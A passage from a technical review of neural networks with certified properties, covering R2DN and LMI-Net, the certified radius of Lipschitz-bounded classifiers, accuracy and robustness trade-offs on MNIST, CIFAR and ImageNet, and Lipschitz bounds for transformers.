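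The formula can also bound the gain of the whole model, but only if $D_{22}$, the direct linear path from input to output, is set to zero. According to the paper, this may limit the model when the bound is tight, and the general case is left to future work. The experiments cover only contraction.

They compare R2DNs with RENs that have a similar number of parameters and whose neurons can be computed in order. The times below are per time step in the first three tasks and per image in the last two, where the network reads the image pixel by pixel.

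| Task | REN | R2DN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| System identification | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4 |
| State estimation | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0 |
| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7 |
| MNIST | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5 |

All measurements come from a graphics processor, which is fast when it can do many calculations at once. A REN computes its neurons one after another and leaves most of that capacity unused, so the speed gap between RENs and R2DNs would probably be smaller on an ordinary processor. R2DNs also trained much faster than RENs, except in state estimation, where training uses short predictions and evaluates the model less often. R2DNs were slightly less accurate than RENs in system identification and on CIFAR-10, but better at state estimation.

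### LMI-Net

LMI-Net applies a matrix inequality to a network's output instead of its weights. Tang and colleagues consider problems that would otherwise require running a semidefinite solver many times, such as finding a stability certificate for each of many similar systems. The network takes a system's matrices $\xi$ and outputs a candidate solution $\hat y$. A final layer then moves $\hat y$ to the nearest $y$ that satisfies $F(y;\xi)\succeq0$.

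This projection has no simple formula, so the layer splits it into two easier ones by introducing a separate matrix $X$. One projection enforces $F(y)=X$, which only requires solving linear equations. The other enforces $X\succeq0$ by replacing the negative eigenvalues of $X$ with zero. The Douglas–Rachford algorithm combines them. Let $z$ stack $y$ and $X$. Each iteration computes

$$w=\Pi_1(z),\qquad v=\Pi_2(2w-z),\qquad z\leftarrow z+v-w ,$$

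where $\Pi_1$ enforces the equation while also pulling $y$ towards $\hat y$, and $\Pi_2$ removes the negative eigenvalues. In the limit, $w$ satisfies both conditions and contains the feasible $y$ closest to $\hat y$.

Training needs the derivative of the projected $y$ with respect to $\hat y$. Differentiating through hundreds of iterations would take a lot of memory. At the limit, however, another iteration changes nothing, so $z=T(z,\hat y)$, where $T$ stands for one iteration. Differentiating this equation gives a linear system for the derivative:

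$$\Big(I-\frac{\partial T}{\partial z}\Big)\frac{\partial z}{\partial\hat y}=\frac{\partial T}{\partial\hat y}.$$

This is implicit differentiation. In practice, Tang and colleagues evaluate it at the last iterate, so the derivative is approximate.

The guarantee also holds exactly only in the limit. For example, the $2\times2$ matrix with ones on its diagonal and $y$ off it is positive semidefinite when $|y|\le1$. Suppose the network produces $y=2$. Removing the negative eigenvalue gives a matrix whose entries are all 1.5, and the closest matrix with ones on its diagonal has $y=1.5$. Repeating the two projections gives 1.25, then 1.125, and so on, always above 1. Douglas–Rachford takes different steps, but its convergence theorem doesn't guarantee a feasible point after any fixed number of them either. LMI-Net's last operation is $\Pi_1$, so its output satisfies the equation exactly but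 may still violate the inequality.

Tang and colleagues tested two tasks on linear systems with two states and a bounded disturbance. In the first, the network had to find an ellipsoid that the state never leaves, and in the second, a stabilising controller as well. They trained with 500 iterations and varied the number after training. The table gives the share of violations on systems unlike the training data, with larger disturbances in the first task and more unstable dynamics in the second.

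| Method | Ellipsoid | Controller and ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 77.7% | 79.2% |
| LMI-Net, 500 iterations | 26.0% | 14.6% |
| LMI-Net, 1,000 iterations | 12.7% | 9.0% |
| LMI-Net, 2,000 iterations | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| LMI-Net, 4,000 iterations | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| Semidefinite solver | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The test counts even the smallest violations, many of which may be harmless. From 1,000 iterations on, every controller stabilised its system, although some certificates were invalid. With the penalty alone, 56.7% of the controllers in the second task left the system unstable.

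An engineer can restore the full guarantee by checking the eigenvalues of each output and calling the solver when the check fails. For the controllers, 500 iterations took 0.33 milliseconds per system, and the solver took 5.07 milliseconds. If the solver takes its usual time on the 14.6% of outputs that fail, the average is about 1.1 milliseconds per system, plus the time for the check. This is faster than running 4,000 iterations, which took 2.6 milliseconds and still left some violations.

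### Formulas compared with barriers

Unlike the barrier method, direct parameterisation needs no feasible starting point, no test or shortening of steps, and no schedule for lowering $\rho$. It also has no barrier keeping the weights away from the edge of the permitted set, and any optimiser works without modification.

The drawback is that each combination of property and architecture needs its own formula. The formula for dense equilibrium networks did not preserve the zeros of a feedforward network, convolutions with zero padding required a new solution of a matrix equation, and R2DN's gain bound still excludes a direct linear path. A barrier needs only a differentiable matrix and a feasible starting point. It can impose a second property by adding another logarithm, whereas two formulas for the same weights generally can't be combined. The closed-loop inequality for a feedforward controller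 contains the plant's fixed matrices, and none of these formulas solves it for the weights. The Youla construction avoids that inequality by giving the controller a different structure.

Weights computed from a formula still need a final check, because rounding errors can push them slightly outside the permitted set. The rigorous Cholesky test from the section on the barrier method works here too, with the multipliers from the formula and a slightly larger bound.

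## What the guarantee costs in accuracy

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a network's outputs can change for a given change in its input. Users of a classifier want to know how far the input can move before the predicted class changes. That distance also depends on the margin between the highest class score and the next highest, so accuracy and a Lipschitz bound aren't enough to judge what a constraint has gained or lost.

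### The certified radius

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. The margin $m$ is the winner's lead over the runner-up. Let $F_y$ be the winning score and $F_j$ any other, and suppose an attacker changes the input by $\delta$. If the vector of scores changes by $d$, the lead $F_y-F_j$ changes by $d_y-d_j$, which is at most $\sqrt2\,\|d\|$ in size and therefore at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. Every lead starts at $m$ or more, so the answer cannot change as long as

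$$\|\delta\|<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing it takes only one pass through the network, because the margin can be calculated directly from the scores.

The MNIST networks that Pauli and colleagues trained with the barrier method in 2022 had an average Lipschitz bound of 16.7. For an image with a margin of 5, the guaranteed radius is $5/(1.414\cdot16.7)\approx0.21$. If the pixels in their 14 by 14 images run from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers a change of 0.21 to a single pixel, or of 0.015 to every pixel, which is about four steps on a grey scale from 0 to 255.

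Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius above a stated size, usually 36/255, 72/255 or 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). These changes are small. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about two thirds of a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

### Why a small bound is not enough

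Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by 10 but leaves the radius and every classification unchanged. The Lipschitz constant alone therefore doesn't measure a classifier's robustness.

The ordinary MNIST networks of 2022 had an average bound of 597 and an accuracy of 97.8%. Dividing their last layer's weights and biases by 36 would lower the average bound to 16.6, matching the barrier-trained networks, without changing any answers. Pauli and colleagues reported only accuracy and bounds for these networks, so their figures don't show that the barrier made the classifiers more robust. It probably did, because cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, rewards large margins, and under a fixed bound a larger margin means a larger radius.

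The 2020 study also reported the loss, which gives a rough estimate of the radius. If an image with ten possible classes has a cross-entropy loss of $\ell$, its margin lies between $-\ln(e^\ell-1)$ and that number plus $\ln9$. The ordinary MNIST network had a loss of 0.09 and a bound of 96.6, so an image with the average loss has a radius between 0.017 and 0.033. The range is 0.12 to 0.30 for the network Pauli and colleagues trained with ADMM. Weight decay gives almost the same range, 0.09 to 0.25, so the main advantage of ADMM over weight decay was its higher accuracy. A few badly misclassified images can dominate an average loss, so these ranges cannot replace a measurement of certified accuracy.

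*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* reports no margins either. Given the Lipschitz bound it reports for its ImageNet network, certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 13,000.

A large margin doesn't prove robustness. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56, a common image classifier, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image itself but falls to zero within a distance of 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image, meaning its prediction is guaranteed not to change within that distance.

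### Three places where accuracy is lost

A constrained network can be less accurate for three reasons:

- the property itself may exclude accurate functions
- the certificate may reject networks that have the property
- the optimiser may miss the best network that the certificate permits.

The guaranteed property's effect on accuracy is easiest to isolate when the target function is known. If the target jumps from $-1$ to 1, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 10 needs an interval of length 0.2 to make the same change, so some error on that interval is unavoidable. In classification, a Lipschitz bound alone does not exclude any classifier, because scaling down the scores can satisfy the bound without changing the predictions. Accurate classifiers can be excluded only by requiring a radius around each input within which the prediction must stay the same. If two images from different classes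 are a distance $D$ apart, their radii cannot add up to more than $D$, because some input between them would then need two different labels.

One can isolate the certificate's effect on accuracy by keeping the bound and the training procedure fixed and changing only how the network satisfies the bound. The LipKernel experiments come close to this. Pauli and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with three kinds of layer: orthogonal layers, which limit each linear map separately, and sandwich and LipKernel layers, which are derived from the matrix inequality.

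| Bound | Layers | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | orthogonal | 94.6% | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| 1 | LipKernel | 96.6% | 95.6% | 92.6% |
| 1 | sandwich | 97.3% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| 2 | orthogonal | 97.7% | 96.3% | 91.8% |
| 2 | LipKernel | 98.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |
| 2 | sandwich | 98.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| 4 | orthogonal | 98.8% | 97.4% | 88.6% |
| 4 | LipKernel | 98.9% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
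| 4 | sandwich | 99.3% | 98.4% | 93.6% |

Unconstrained networks reached 99.0% accuracy. With a bound of 1, accuracy was 4.4 points lower with orthogonal layers and 1.7 points lower with sandwich layers. Some of the difference between the two layers may come from the optimiser, since one formula can be easier to train than another.

Pauli and colleagues also searched for the steepest slopes in the trained networks. The steepest slope they found in the sandwich networks with a bound of 1 was 0.914, so calculating the Lipschitz constant exactly could enlarge these networks' radii by at most 9%. For LipKernel networks with pooling layers, the steepest slope found was 0.759, so an exact calculation could enlarge the radii by up to 32%.

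Comparing training methods isolates the optimiser's effect on accuracy only if the methods all allow the same set of networks. A 2022 comparison required projection, ADMM and the barrier method with fixed multipliers to meet a Lipschitz bound of 50 on a two-dimensional problem. ADMM's accuracy was about five points below that of the other two, and if all three used similar multipliers, most of that gap comes from the optimiser. Comparing sandwich layers with the barrier method would isolate the optimiser's effect better, because both can reach essentially every network that LipSDP certifies.

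The constraint also limits overfitting, which can improve accuracy by more than the three losses reduce it. An unconstrained network's output can change sharply to fit a single mislabelled example, and the network then misclassifies correctly labelled examples nearby. A constrained network is less able to do this, which would explain why ADMM improved test accuracy in the plane in 2020. The benefit depends on the data and the setup, and it did not appear in the Lip-Loop experiments in the plane.

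### Do robustness and accuracy conflict?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some data force a choice between robustness and accuracy. Their argument uses an artificial problem, given here with specific numbers. Every example has a label of 1 or $-1$ and 10,001 features. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the other 10,000 is 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so on its own it predicts the label only slightly better than chance. However, the sign of the average of these weak features matches the label 99.9% of the time.

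An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can reverse the weak features, which lowers the averaging classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy but can never exceed it. Training for robustness therefore has to give up the weak features that training for accuracy favours.

The conflict in this example depends on how one measures the change. Altering 10,000 features by 0.06 each is a change of Euclidean length 6. An attacker limited to length 1 can push the strong feature to zero, but the averaging classifier keeps an accuracy of 97.7%. Under Euclidean length, the measure that Lipschitz certificates use, the more accurate classifier is therefore also more robust. The conflict returns if the strong feature takes the values 10 and $-10$ and the attacker may again make changes of length 6. Accuracy and robustness conflict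 when the attacker can move an example about as far as the informative features separate the classes.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) argues the opposite, that Lipschitz-bounded classifiers can be as accurate as unconstrained ones and that the loss sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The simplest argument for the first claim is that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the same predictions.

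A small example illustrates the second claim. Ten positive examples lie at $x=1$ and one negative example at $x=0$. The sign of the score $F(x)$ gives the class, and the certified radius is $|F|/L$. With $L=1$, the function $F(x)=x-0.5$ classifies all eleven correctly. Minimising cross-entropy under the same bound gives $F(1)=2.43$ and $F(0)=1.43$, which misclassifies the negative example. This happens because raising both scores from $F(x)=x-0.5$ to these values reduces the total loss on the ten positive examples by more than it increases the loss on the negative one.

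With a bound of 10, the loss is smallest at $F(1)=6.16$ and $F(0)=-3.84$. The network then classifies all eleven examples correctly, but the radius of the positive ones falls from 2.43 to 0.62. Keeping the bound at 1 and multiplying the scores by 10 inside the loss would have the same effect. With a bound of 1, the network would also classify every example correctly if the loss stopped decreasing for margins above 0.4.

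For certified training, Brau and colleagues describe a version of cross-entropy that subtracts an offset from the correct class's score, so that score has to beat the others by at least that much, and then divides all scores by a number called the temperature. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a logit annealing loss, which weakens the reward for examples whose margin is already large enough.

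Results from trained networks support Béthune and colleagues on the role of the loss. A network with a bound of 4 is a network with a bound of 1 whose scores have been multiplied by 4, so changing the bound in the LipKernel experiments amounted to changing the scale of the loss. Raising the bound from 1 to 4 improved the clean accuracy of the sandwich networks from 97.3% to 99.3%, while certified accuracy at 108/255 rose and then fell. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) kept the bound at 1 and trained the same two-billion-parameter architecture for two radii on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Clean accuracy was 57.0% when they trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% for a radius of 1.

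The claim about matching accuracy shows that a bounded network can be accurate, but not that it can also have useful radii. A rescaled copy of an ordinary network has the same decision boundaries, so images lie just as close to them and an attack succeeds just as easily. Training must also be able to find a network with both properties, and Lai and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz-bounded models cannot learn large margins because their capacity is limited.

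According to Brau and colleagues, networks with a bound of 1 and ReLU activations can approximate every function with that bound if they include shortcuts. However, their proof covers only functions with a single output, so it does not apply to classifiers with many classes, which have one output per class.

### Certified accuracy on photographs

The table compares sandwich and SLL layers, which come from semidefinite certificates, with layers that constrain each linear map separately. Among the latter, the Cayley network uses orthogonal matrices, AOL rescales its matrices so that they never stretch a vector, and BRONet (Lai and colleagues) builds orthogonal matrices from reflections. Hu and colleagues compiled the figures, all for networks trained without generated images.

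| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10: clean | 36/255 | 108/255 | CIFAR-100: clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 26M | – | – | – | 46.3% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| SLL | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% | 47.8% | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| Cayley | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% | 43.3% | 29.2% | 11.0% |
| AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% | 43.7% | 33.7% | 20.7% |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
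| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |

LipNeXt leads at the smaller radius, but AOL and SLL both do better at 108/255 on CIFAR-10. The LipNeXt paper mentions only AOL as an exception. AOL and SLL trade clean accuracy for robustness at the larger radius, and their clean accuracy is more than ten points below LipNeXt's.

LipNeXt consists almost entirely of steps that preserve length. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels of the image, and some channels then shift by one pixel to pass information between neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues prove that, for images that wrap around at the edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The activation function takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged. The optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal during training,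 so the network needs no formula to recompute them at every step.

The largest LipNeXt model reaches a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255. The paper claims an improvement of 3 points over earlier work, but BRONet had already reached 40.7% with less than a twentieth of the parameters. BRONet's result relied on generated training images, which LipNeXt did not use here. The progress is clearer at a radius of 1, where certified accuracy rose from 14.2% to 22.4%.

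The constraints that make these networks certifiable still lower their clean accuracy. The ResNet-18 analysed with LipDiff in the RS-LMI comparison classified 66% of ImageNet images correctly, while the much larger LipNeXt classified 57%. Part of the gap is probably due to LipNeXt still being too small. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making it four times as wide raised its clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

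More training data helps too. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 result in which doubling the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues found that making LipNeXt even larger improved clean accuracy on the small CIFAR datasets but lowered certified accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting. Adding images from a generative model solved this.

Certified accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. Lai and colleagues tested BRONet on CIFAR-10 with attacks that can change every colour value by up to a fixed amount. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 68.8% when the limit was 2/255, and to 21.0% when it was 8/255. Methods designed for such attacks have a certified accuracy of about 35% at 8/255, although their clean accuracy is around 50%. A network trained for Euclidean radii may therefore offer little protection against larger changes spread over every pixel.

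Software errors can make these figures wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded. Some programs also estimate a matrix's norm from below, which can make the radius too large. LipDiff's fast version estimates an eigenvalue in the same way.

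### Does the joint certificate give better networks?

The joint certificate helps in small networks. Sandwich layers beat orthogonal layers on both clean and certified accuracy at every bound in the LipKernel experiments. In the comparison with AOL, which used networks with pooling, LipKernel had higher clean accuracy at every bound, but at a bound of 2 and a radius of 108/255, AOL certified 80.4% of the images and LipKernel 77.8%. Pauli and colleagues' claim that LipKernel is significantly more robust than AOL at bounds of 1 and 2 is therefore too broad.

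In the CIFAR-100 table, sandwich layers reach a certified accuracy of 20.3% at 108/255, compared with 11.0% for Cayley layers, but the networks came from different papers with different training procedures. A later comparison, which Hu and colleagues take from Lai and colleagues, adds generated images and uses networks of more similar size.

| Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10: clean | 108/255 | CIFAR-100: clean | 108/255 |
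|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL | 83M | 85.6% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 27.0% |
| Cayley | 68M | 86.7% | 54.3% | 61.1% | 27.5% |
| BRO | 68M | 87.2% | 54.5% | 61.6% | 27.2% |
| LipNeXt | 512M | 92.7% | 55.8% | 63.6% | 28.3% |

Here the Cayley network is slightly ahead of SLL. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 22 points higher than that of the Cayley network in the earlier table. The newer network is larger and was trained on more data with a newer procedure, and together these changes mattered far more than the choice of layer. This comparison omits Sandwich layers, so the full joint certificate might still help.

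The semidefinite certificate's advantage over the product bound, which multiplies the layers' norms, might shrink when networks are trained under that bound. The product bound is loose when one layer stretches directions that the next one shrinks, or when the activation functions flatten the signal, and training under it discourages both. Hu and colleagues report that even AOL and SLL layers, which are not required to be orthogonal, end up nearly orthogonal. LipNeXt's absolute value also has slopes of $-1$ and 1, so the semidefinite certificate cannot gain anything by ruling out negative slopes. For networks built this way, the product bound may already be close to the true Lipschitz constant.

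Sandwich layers may be more useful when the number of parameters is limited. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a sandwich network with 39 million parameters certified 13.4% of the images at 108/255. BRONet certified 12.1% with 75 million parameters, and SLL 12.0% with 1.1 billion. The highest result was 15.2%, from LipNeXt, which has 64 million parameters and doesn't use the joint certificate.

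### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to bound because of attention. They represent each piece of the input as a vector, called a token, and an attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of tokens, so changing one token also changes how the layer weights the others.

Take three one-dimensional tokens, $t$, $c$ and $-c$, and leave out the trained weights. The layer's output for the first token is

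$$\frac{t\,e^{t^2}+c\,e^{tc}-c\,e^{-tc}}{e^{t^2}+e^{tc}+e^{-tc}} ,$$

and its slope at $t=0$ is $(1+2c^2)/3$. For $c=10$ the slope is 67, and for $c=100$ it is 6,667. No finite Lipschitz constant covers all inputs.

One remedy is to replace the products with negative squared distances, but Brau and colleagues note that the resulting bound worsens with sequence length. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *LipShiFT* (2025) describes a shift-based vision transformer with deterministic certificates for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and trains it with a scheme similar to those for convolutional networks.

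*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports how much accuracy language models can lose under a small Lipschitz bound. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% validation accuracy on internet text. Matching the ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to certify anything in practice, although the true sensitivity may be far lower.

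Switching the optimiser from AdamW, a standard choice, to Muon, whose updates have a fixed spectral norm, also reduced the bound without changing performance. The constrained models trained without layer normalisation and other common stabilising measures, which is useful in practice even when the bound is too large to certify an answer.
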